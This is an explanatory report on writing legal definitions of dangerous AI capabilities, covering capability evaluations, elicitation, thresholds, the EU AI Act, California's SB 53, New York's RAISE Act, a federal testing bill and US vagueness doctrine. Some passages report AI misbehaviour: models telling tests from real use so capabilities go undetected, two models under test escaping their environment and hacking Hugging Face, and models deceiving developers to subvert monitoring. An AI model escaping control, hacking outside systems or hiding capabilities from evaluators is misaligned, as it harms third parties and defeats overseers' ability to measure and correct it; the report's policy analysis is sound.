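# Defining dangerous AI capabilities so that they can be measured and enforced in law

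## What a capability definition has to do

A capability definition is the wording in a law or company policy that determines when an artificial intelligence (AI) system counts as having a dangerous capability. A dangerous capability is something a system can do, whether or not it has ever done it, that could lead to severe harm, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. When a system meets the definition, the developer must take some action, such as notifying a regulator, tightening security, or holding back a release.

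*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) argued that lawmakers should define what a law covers by naming the sources of risk, including capabilities. It advised against using the term "AI" for this purpose because the term covers both game-playing programs and medical diagnosis.

### The systems and the tests

Capability definitions mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A model consists of an architecture, which sets out a computation, and a very large set of numbers called parameters, which are set during training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) proposes that the law adopt this definition of a model and define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The distinction can decide who is liable. In China's AlienChat case, which the paper discusses,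 a court convicted the developers of a chat application over obscene material. The court attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because parts of the application had led the model to produce the material.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions, using tools such as a web browser, with little or no human oversight. The software that turns a model into an agent is its scaffold, or harness. It passes instructions to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results.

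Capability evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), whose contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes, argued for using them to test for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the common designs. The cheapest compares a new model's scores on benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks) with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. Another design tests whether the model removes a bottleneck. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from building a biological weapon, testers check whether the model can supply that skill. The most expensive design simulates part of the attack, gives the model to some novices and not to others,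 and compares how often each group succeeds.

All of these depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a system to show its full ability, for example by giving it better instructions, more tools or more computing time. If elicitation is poor, a low score is weak evidence about what a determined user could get from the same model.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy tying safeguards to levels of capability. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that issued or updated one during 2025. In a framework, the developer typically makes "if-then" commitments to apply particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular level of capability. Most such commitments were still voluntary at the time of the report, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make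 some of the practices legal requirements.

### From harm to duty in five links

The if-then form rests on a longer chain, which starts with a harm and a capability that could cause it. Since nobody can observe a capability directly, the next step is an indicator, a measurable quantity that serves as evidence of the capability. A threshold on the indicator marks where the duty begins, and a legal consequence specifies the duty. The examples below show the chain for a familiar danger and a newer one, with invented thresholds and duties.

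| Link | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | An attack with mass casualties | AI progress too fast for safety work and regulators to keep up |
| Capability | Guiding a novice through the laboratory work | Doing the work of AI researchers |
| Indicator | Rise in novices' success rate in a simulated task | Score on a set of research tasks |
| Threshold | Success rate doubles | Score equals that of a human expert |
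| Consequence | No release without extra safeguards | Outside review before the next large training run |

The first column is easier to defend. Developers find the capability by threat modelling, in which they work out with specialists how someone could use the model to cause the harm and which steps the model would make easier. For biological and cyber attacks, they can reason from past cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that autonomous behaviour, a category in which it includes fully automated AI research, has no such precedents and no established method of assessment.

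The columns also differ in whose ability they describe. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) separates claims about what a model can do from claims about what people can do by using it. A model that cannot write working malware may still enable an inexperienced programmer to write some. A clause on biological weapons usually has to describe what the model "enables a person to" do, while a clause on autonomy has to describe what the model itself can do.

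Drafters can easily forget to specify the baseline against which a threshold is measured. According to the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 description of the frameworks, Anthropic made its first assessment of risk against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools did not already make possible. A fixed baseline keeps the comparison stable but can hold a careful developer to a standard that its rivals ignore. If the baseline moves as tools improve, many models can each add a small risk without crossing the threshold, even as the total risk grows. A clause that applies to models that "significantly increase" a risk, but names no baseline, does not settle which comparison to use.

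A law can also attach a consequence to an indicator and a threshold without requiring anyone to test what a model can do. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as using compute as a proxy. Capability thresholds connect more directly to the hazard, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. They are also easier to measure at present than risk itself, but on their own they can miss how people will use a system after its release.

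### Why a capability is harder to define than a concentration

Three capabilities are especially hard for drafters to define. Autonomy is a system's ability to pursue a goal without human help or supervision, whether or not it has permission to do so. Long-horizon planning is choosing and adjusting many steps that depend on one another to reach a distant goal. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing better AI systems.

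They overlap. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines "autonomous planning" as developing and executing multi-step strategies with little or no human guidance, which combines the first two. A drafter has reason to keep those two separate, because they are different dangers and probably call for different duties. One system may finish ten-minute jobs entirely alone, while another may plan a year's project well but need a person to step in every afternoon.

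A legal limit on lead in drinking water has advantages that a limit on a dangerous AI capability lacks. An inspector can take a sample for a laboratory to measure, a second laboratory will get nearly the same number, and lead will be the same substance next year.

A capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) defines capabilities as those dispositions whose realisation we have an interest in. Harding and Sharadin give a more exact account for AI models, in which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Reliable success therefore shows that the model has the capability, but failure shows that it doesn't only if the model was, in the relevant sense, trying. Evaluators can no longer safely assume that it was, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly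 distinguish tests from real use and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

The ability also depends on what surrounds the model. The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens (fragments of text) and returns a score for each token that might come next. Harding and Sharadin take the model to be this function and treat everything else, including the rule for picking a token and the scaffold, as background conditions. On that view, "this model can do X" is shorthand for "this model can do X with these tools and this much computing time".

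Test conditions can change a score considerably. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so scaffold structure may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results went against Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

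Other evidence suggests that the harness has a smaller effect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness. In its own tests, no harness consistently scored best across models. The choice of model probably matters more than the choice of harness in most cases, but a five-point difference is still enough to determine whether a model close to a legal threshold falls above or below it.

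A model's score can also depend on how much computing the test allows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Going from one million to ten million tokens per attempt added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, though the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical test, a much larger increase in tokens added 0.3 points. Regulators have no standard correction for scores from tests that allow fewer tokens.

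Lastly, what is being measured keeps changing. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can understate each generation by more than the last. A measurement that was right at release can also be wrong a few months later for the same parameters, because developers add improvements such as tools and better prompting after the main training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training.

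### Four tests for the wording

A drafter can put four questions to any proposed definition:

1. Does the wording track the danger?
2. Can someone measure it?
3. Does it resist gaming, meaning changes to the measured result that leave the danger as it was?
4. Can a court apply it?

Most of this has a basis in existing law. Schuett drew six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US sources. A definition must not be over-inclusive, which would violate the principle of proportionality, or under-inclusive, which would make the law ineffective. Together, these two requirements amount to the first question. Practicability is close to the second. Precision and understandability, which come from the EU principle of legal certainty and the US vagueness doctrine, belong to the fourth. The last requirement, flexibility as technology advances, affects all the questions. Schuett does not list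 gaming separately, but it needs its own entry here because developers usually run the tests themselves and have a financial stake in the result.

Schuett notes that a definition of AI based on achieving goals would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Capability definitions have the same gap. They cover systems that are dangerous because they are competent, so a law against harm from incompetent systems needs different wording.

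A test can produce a precise number without measuring the capability it is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether someone can tell Ming vases from forgeries by using only vases from the Yuan dynasty. The result is informative only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. Researchers call this match between a test and its target construct validity. AI benchmarks often lack evidence of it, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in support of this criticism. A test named for a narrow capability may also measure something broader. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, cites earlier work in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score. If the same is true of a test of "autonomy", a threshold based on it will cover every strong model, whether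 or not the model can work alone.

### Two clauses compared

Suppose a legislature wants developers to give notice before they release AI models that can act without supervision. One draft law covers any "highly autonomous" model. Another covers any model that "scores 70% or more on test X", a set of office tasks that the model must finish without human help.

The first draft names the danger and covers kinds of systems that nobody has thought of yet. But "highly" has no measurable threshold, so a court would have to decide what it means case by case, and a US court might find the clause too vague to enforce. A developer would have no score to manipulate, but could add a button for human approval and argue that the model is therefore not autonomous, even though its ability is unchanged.

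Under the second draft, a judge only has to read a number, but that number tracks the danger less closely. The draft would not cover a model that could run a fraud unaided for weeks but handles spreadsheets badly and scores 65%, yet it would cover a harmless office assistant that scores 75%. Developers could also game it easily. Suppose a model scores 62% with a million tokens per task and 73% with ten million, a difference about as large as the average gain on FrontierMath. Both results are honest, and the developer chooses which one to report.

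The obvious fix is to write the test conditions into the clause, for example 70% on test X, with ten million tokens per task and the best result from three named scaffolds. That removes the easy way around the clause, but it also makes the test more expensive and makes the judge rely on expert witnesses, and the numbers will go out of date. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, all six models were still improving at ten million tokens on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The drafter could replace the numbers with "the best available elicitation", which will not go out of date, but then a court has to decide what "best available" means, and that is not obviously easier than deciding what "highly autonomous" means.

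## Deciding what the definition will trigger

Whether "highly autonomous" is good enough wording depends on what happens to a developer whose model meets it. If the developer only has to notify the regulator, a company that is unsure whether its model counts will probably send a notice anyway. The notice takes a few days' work, and the regulator can ignore the ones about harmless models. If the law instead forbids the release of any model that meets the same wording, the company could lose its product, so it has a strong reason to argue that its model is not "highly" autonomous.

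Suppose a company that cares only about money thinks there is a probability *p* that a court would find its model covered. If complying costs *C* and the penalty for wrongly ignoring the duty is *F*, the company complies when *p* × *F* is greater than *C*. If, to use invented figures, sending a notice costs $20,000 and the penalty is $1 million, the company sends the notice whenever *p* is above 2%, so vague wording hardly matters. If complying means holding back a product worth $200 million, the company won't comply to avoid a $1 million penalty, even when it is certain that the law covers its model. With a $400 million penalty, it complies only when *p* is above 50%, so its decision depends heavily on how it expects a court to read the definition.

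A drafter should decide what a definition will trigger before choosing its wording. The heavier the legal consequence, the more a developer needs to know in advance whether its model is covered. This is only a rule of thumb, since the law sometimes attaches heavy liability to vague terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued for a federal duty to avoid releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risks". A court can apply a word like "unreasonable" to the facts after an accident, but the word is much less help to a company deciding whether it may release a model.

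### The EU AI Act defines the capability itself

So far, lawmakers have either defined the capability in the statute or required each developer to write its own definition and then held the developer to it.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) reproduces, defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models.

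This definition ranks models against each other and doesn't name any ability. That keeps it from going out of date, but it also means a model can drop out of the definition while remaining just as dangerous. Suppose a model released this year can guide a novice through making a pathogen. In two years, better models will exist, and the definition, read literally, will no longer cover the old model because it won't "match" the most advanced ones.

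In practice, models are classified as presenting a systemic risk mainly through the presumption at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which was still in the text of the European Commission's *Article 51* on 27 July 2026. A provider can contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk.

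The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out the criteria in Annex XIII, which begin with measures of size (parameters, training data and compute) and also include autonomy. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission advises that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. EU law thus already gives autonomy a legal effect without defining it. This is tolerable because an official weighs autonomy alongside other criteria, and because designation leads to duties to assess and report rather than an automatic ban.

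A definition can still cover many more developers than the duties were meant for. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would owe the systemic-risk duties. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years.

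### The Code of Practice uses loose words for analysis and tighter ones for stopping

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the Act's duties. An appendix to its Safety and Security chapter lists 14 kinds of capability, including the three that are hardest to define: "capabilities to operate autonomously", "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" and "capabilities to automate AI research and development". The chapter's glossary defines "deception" and "near miss" but none of these three.

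The drafters could reasonably leave the items on the list undefined because the list triggers little. Developers who sign the Code treat each item as a potential source of systemic risk when they identify a model's risks. If a developer reads "long-horizon planning" too broadly, it analyses a scenario it could have skipped.

The appendix also separates what a model can do from what it is allowed to do. It lists operating autonomously as a capability, but puts "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" in a separate list of circumstances surrounding the model. A drafter can copy that structure to close the loophole created by a human-approval button.

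The Code sets stricter requirements where more is at stake. Under Measure 4.2, signatories go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as withholding or recalling the model, and then assess it again. They base that decision on risk tiers that they write themselves. Measure 4.1 requires these tiers to be defined in terms of capabilities and to be "measurable", and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

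Tiers can be hard to measure even when they are required to be measurable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published the *Safety Security Framework*, an example that a developer could adapt to the Code. Its unacceptable tier for cyber offence is a model that can autonomously carry out attacks of the sophistication and scale "typically associated with nation-state cyber operations", at no more than the cost of hiring human experts to do the same. An evaluator could estimate the cost, but it is harder to see how to test whether an attack meets the nation-state standard, and two competent evaluators might well disagree about the same model. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, so an official at least has the chance to object to such wording.

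### California defines the harm and leaves the capability to the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the other technique. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

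What the statute defines in detail is a harm. "Catastrophic risk", in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. During the incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
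- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"

Autonomy here describes what a model did during an event. That is easier to prove than an ability, because a court can check the logs to see whether anyone was supervising. Long-horizon planning and AI research automation do not appear. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but amendments merged that definition into "catastrophic risk", according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

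The Act also refers to capabilities in its requirement for a safety framework. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The Act sets no capability thresholds of its own. A California State Assembly committee wrote in its summer 2025 analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. If a developer breaks its own framework, only the Attorney General can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

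SB 53 also defines the same terms more broadly where the consequence is milder. The Act protects employees who report dangers, and an over-inclusive definition does little harm when its only effect is to protect someone who spoke up in good faith. For this purpose, the Act widens both "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The first covers a developer's foundation models whether or not they passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The second includes theft of a model's parameters that causes property damage, whereas the developer has to report such a theft to the state only if it causes death or bodily injury.

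A reporting duty tied to actual harm can miss incidents that reveal capabilities regulators would want to know about. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident did not trigger SB 53 and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. This is largely because of the law's wording. Loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Evading control counts towards a catastrophic risk only in an incident that could reach the law's casualty or damage thresholds. A further category covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its monitoring, but it requires a demonstration of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

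In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. It proposed that developers monitor for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. "Could" sets a low threshold, which seems right for a duty to monitor and report. The threshold would be far too low for a ban on release, since it might cover almost any model that is good at security work.

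### What happens to a policy written as a voluntary statement

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that by August 2024, companies' voluntary frameworks had thresholds for dangers such as autonomous replication and automated AI research. A company that misjudged one of those thresholds faced embarrassment. SB 53 attached a penalty to this existing practice, which the legislature's findings describe as voluntary.

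Suppose a company's policy says, "Before deploying a model that can substantially automate our research, we will apply enhanced security." While the policy was voluntary, the company decided what "substantially automate" meant, and its engineers may have kept the phrase vague because they expected to learn more. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can ask a court to decide what the phrase meant, whether the model had reached that point and whether the security was "enhanced". The vagueness will make it hard for the state to prove a breach and will leave the company unsure whether it is safe from a claim.

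A developer that fails to follow its own framework because of an honest mistake may have no defence under SB 53. The Act excuses a developer's misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no matching exception for failing to follow a framework, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. A developer could plausibly misread its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in an early dispute over whether a release complied with SB 53, OpenAI described the relevant wording of its own framework as "ambiguous".

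The technique also gives a company's lawyers good reason to make the next version of its policy vaguer, because more precise commitments create greater legal exposure. A company that promises only to "consider enhanced security where appropriate" can hardly violate its policy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group that brought the complaint against OpenAI, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it.

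SB 53 places some limits on how developers set their thresholds. A developer's framework must describe thresholds of some kind. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which lets outsiders see when a threshold is weakened. The developer may still weaken it, so SB 53 is much less effective at stopping a company from rewriting its policy than at stopping it from quietly ignoring the policy.

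The Act has another gap because it defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A promise about AI research automation is therefore binding only if it belongs to those protocols, and it is unclear whether a company could designate a narrow document as its legal framework and keep more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary one. A drafter who cares about a particular capability can avoid this problem by naming it in the statute. For example, the statute could require every framework to include a threshold for autonomy and let the developer set the level. This would be a compromise between the two techniques. The Code of Practice already comes close to it by specifying risks, such as loss of control, for which every signatory must write tiers.

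### New York adds a regulator

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same duty to write and comply with a framework.

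The differences are mostly in the consequences. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each matter in its framework. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that period can start once they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The shorter deadline makes the same loose wording harder to apply, because a company has three days to decide whether what it saw was a "loss of control".

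A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the state's scheme. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that the department can adopt regulations after public notice and comment. The department might use that power to specify how detailed a threshold must be, which no Californian agency can do under SB 53.

One provision resembles a ban. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement, mainly about its ownership and contacts, and paid a share of the office's costs. The trigger is based on the compute and revenue figures, which a company can check before it starts, and doesn't mention capabilities.

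### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes testing compulsory

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill with a much heavier consequence, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). As Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises it, nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and gave the department any materials it requested, including the model's parameters. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

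The bill's drafters also tied the prohibition to a number rather than to a description of capabilities. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" partly by an ability to operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments. If that definition triggered daily fines, the phrase "long periods" would invite litigation. The drafters use it only to help determine what the department tests for, so a broad reading leads to some extra testing.

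The prohibition is also narrow. It depends on whether a developer takes part in the programme, and the summary mentions no test result that would bar a model from release. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan that could recommend standards or licensing. One advantage of this sequence is that Congress would have measurements before it had to write a capability threshold. One drawback is that, in the meantime, a developer could release a model that had done alarmingly well on tests of dangerous capabilities.

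### What is in force in December 2026

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including by recalling models, since 2 August 2026. Providers may show compliance by means other than the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which also gives both dates. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act is law but applies only from 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). S. 2938 has been in a Senate committee since September 2025 and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

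A federal law on the same subject could displace, or pre-empt, both state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put federal broadband funding at risk for states with laws that the administration considers onerous (The Next Web, 2026). The order did not repeal any state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a national framework, the Great American AI Act, which would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that pre-emption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the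 federal government involved.

No such compromise had become law by early December. In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting the administration's efforts (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Anyone drafting a state definition now should assume that Congress may replace or copy it.

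### Consequence, wording and who decides

| Text and status | Consequence | Wording that triggers it | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The provider at first; the Commission can designate a model |
| Code of Practice, list of capabilities (voluntary) | Consider the capability when identifying risks | "Capabilities to operate autonomously" and 13 other items | The developer |
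| Code of Practice, Measures 4.1 and 4.2 (voluntary) | Hold back, restrict or recall the model until its risks are acceptable | "Measurable" capability tiers that the developer writes | The developer; the AI Office sees the framework |
| SB 53, framework duty (in force) | Up to $1 million for each breach of the developer's own framework | The developer's thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk" | The developer sets them; a court decides if the Attorney General sues |
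| SB 53, incident reports (in force) | Report to the state within 15 days | Mostly harm, such as loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | The developer at first; a court if the Attorney General sues |
| RAISE Act, framework duty (from 1 January 2027) | Up to $1 million for a first breach, then up to $3 million | As in California, but described "in detail" | As in California, with a state office that can make rules |
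| RAISE Act, disclosure statement (from 1 January 2027) | No developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without one | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | The state office |
| S. 2938 (bill in committee) | No deployment without joining federal tests; at least $1 million a day | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The Department of Energy runs the tests; Congress decides what follows from them |

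## How courts treat uncertain terms

Under American constitutional law, laws with heavier consequences need clearer wording, so courts accept looser language in a law that fines businesses than in one that sends people to prison. They don't expect perfect precision in either, because no drafter can supply it.

### Why no definition settles every case

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 paper, *Verifiability*. If someone found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation, the existing definition wouldn't settle whether it was gold, because nobody who uses the word ever considered such a case.

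Waismann distinguished open texture, which he called the "possibility of vagueness", from vagueness itself. He thought better rules could fix vagueness but not open texture. For example, people already disagree about how many grains make a heap, and a more exact rule, such as at least 100 grains, would end the disagreement. "Gold" causes no such trouble in daily use, but no rule could cover everything chemists might discover.

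H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who wrote it had cars and buses in mind, and never decided whether the quiet of the park mattered more than the pleasure of children with toy cars. Hart explained that drafters can't foresee every case, so they leave some of their aims undecided. A judge then has to make the choice that the drafters didn't make. Hart didn't regard this as a failure, since a rule that settled every case in advance would settle many of them before anyone knew what issues they raised.

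Lon Fuller replied in 1958 to an earlier version of Hart's example. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule against vehicles forbids it. Fuller concluded that judges need to know a rule's purpose even when its wording seems to fit. If he's right, drafters should state the purpose in the statute so that judges don't have to guess it.

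"Highly autonomous" is vague because it doesn't say how much autonomy is enough, and a number would fix that. Open texture is a different problem, in which a term's meaning is uncertain in cases the drafter didn't foresee. Suppose a law covers a model that can finish a month's work "without supervision", and a developer has a second model watch the first and correct it. It is unclear whether the first model is then unsupervised. A drafter who thinks of this case can write "without human supervision". But a developer could then add a human-approval button, and a court would have to decide whether someone who clicks it without understanding the model's steps is supervising.

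### When a rule is worth its cost

Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, while courts work out the content of a standard, such as "reasonable care", afterwards. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* explains that a rule costs more to write, because someone has to investigate the problem and settle on the answer in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because everyone who needs the answer has to work it out or pay a lawyer to predict it.

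Kaplow argued that the choice between a specific rule and a general standard depends mainly on how often people will apply the law. If thousands of firms dispose of the same chemical, a regulator should study it once and put it on a list. If one firm disposes of an obscure chemical once, it's cheaper to forbid dumping "hazardous" substances and investigate that chemical only if the case arises.

Suppose a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard, but each application of the standard costs *A* more than each application of the rule. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications exceeds *W* / *A*. For example, suppose writing a capability test into law costs $4 million more than writing "highly autonomous", and each use of the vaguer phrase costs an extra $200,000 in legal advice and expert evidence. *W* / *A* is then 20, so with ten model releases a year, the rule pays for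 itself after two years. If the test goes out of date after one year and needs replacing, the standard is cheaper.

For frontier AI, the choice between a standard and a rule is difficult. Few companies build frontier models and the technology changes quickly, and both facts favour a standard. But frequent use favours a rule, and developers apply a definition far more often than they release models, because a careful company also checks internal versions and updates. Courts can make a standard more like a rule by deciding cases, as Kaplow noted, but a lawsuit can easily take longer than a model stays on the market.

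The formula leaves out mistakes. Under a standard, some companies will guess what the law requires instead of paying for advice, and some will guess wrong. Kaplow's full account includes the effect on behaviour, which for a dangerous capability could matter much more than legal fees. This effect is probably the best economic argument for paying to write a rule even when few companies will use it.

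### How vague is too vague

In the United States, a law that is too unclear violates the constitutional guarantee of due process. Under the usual test, stated in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a law must give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits, and it must give police, judges and juries standards explicit enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

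Richard Grayned was convicted after joining a demonstration outside an Illinois high school, under a city ordinance against wilfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, remarking that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". Almost any noise might tend to disturb a session, but the Court expected Illinois courts to read the phrase as covering only actual or imminent disturbance, as they had read similar words before. It also helped that a judge could measure the noise against the normal activity of a particular school.

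*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) explains why regulators of business get more room. An Illinois village required a licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that sold pipes alongside records and jewellery challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it, and lost. The Court gave several reasons for testing economic regulation less strictly:

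- Its subject matter is often narrower.
- Businesses can be expected to read the law before they act.
- They may be able to ask the regulator what a term means.

It also said that vagueness is more tolerable when penalties are civil rather than criminal, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. A requirement that the defendant acted knowingly can reduce vagueness, since a person who knows what they are doing is less likely to break the law without realizing it.

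This laxer test suits a large AI developer well, because the company has lawyers, knows more about its models than anyone else does, and can ask a regulator before release. A civil duty to report "highly autonomous" models would therefore probably survive a vagueness challenge. The same phrase in a criminal statute would be much more vulnerable to that challenge. Even then, a company usually couldn't escape by showing that the law is vague as applied to others, because *Hoffman Estates* also holds that someone whose own conduct is clearly covered cannot make that argument.

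### Risk in an imagined case

Capability laws are mostly about risk, and the Supreme Court has struck down several laws about risk. The leading case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal statute raised the sentence for illegal gun possession from a maximum of ten years to a minimum of fifteen if the defendant had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The term included any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors argued that Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun met this definition.

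Under the Court's earlier decisions, a judge had to imagine the "ordinary case" of possessing a shotgun and estimate the risk in that, rather than look at what Johnson had done with his. The statute gave judges no way to decide whether the ordinary owner was a collector with a gun in the attic or a robber on the way to a bank. It also didn't specify how much risk was enough. The Court held that these two uncertainties together made the clause void, and pointed to its own repeated failures to find a workable test.

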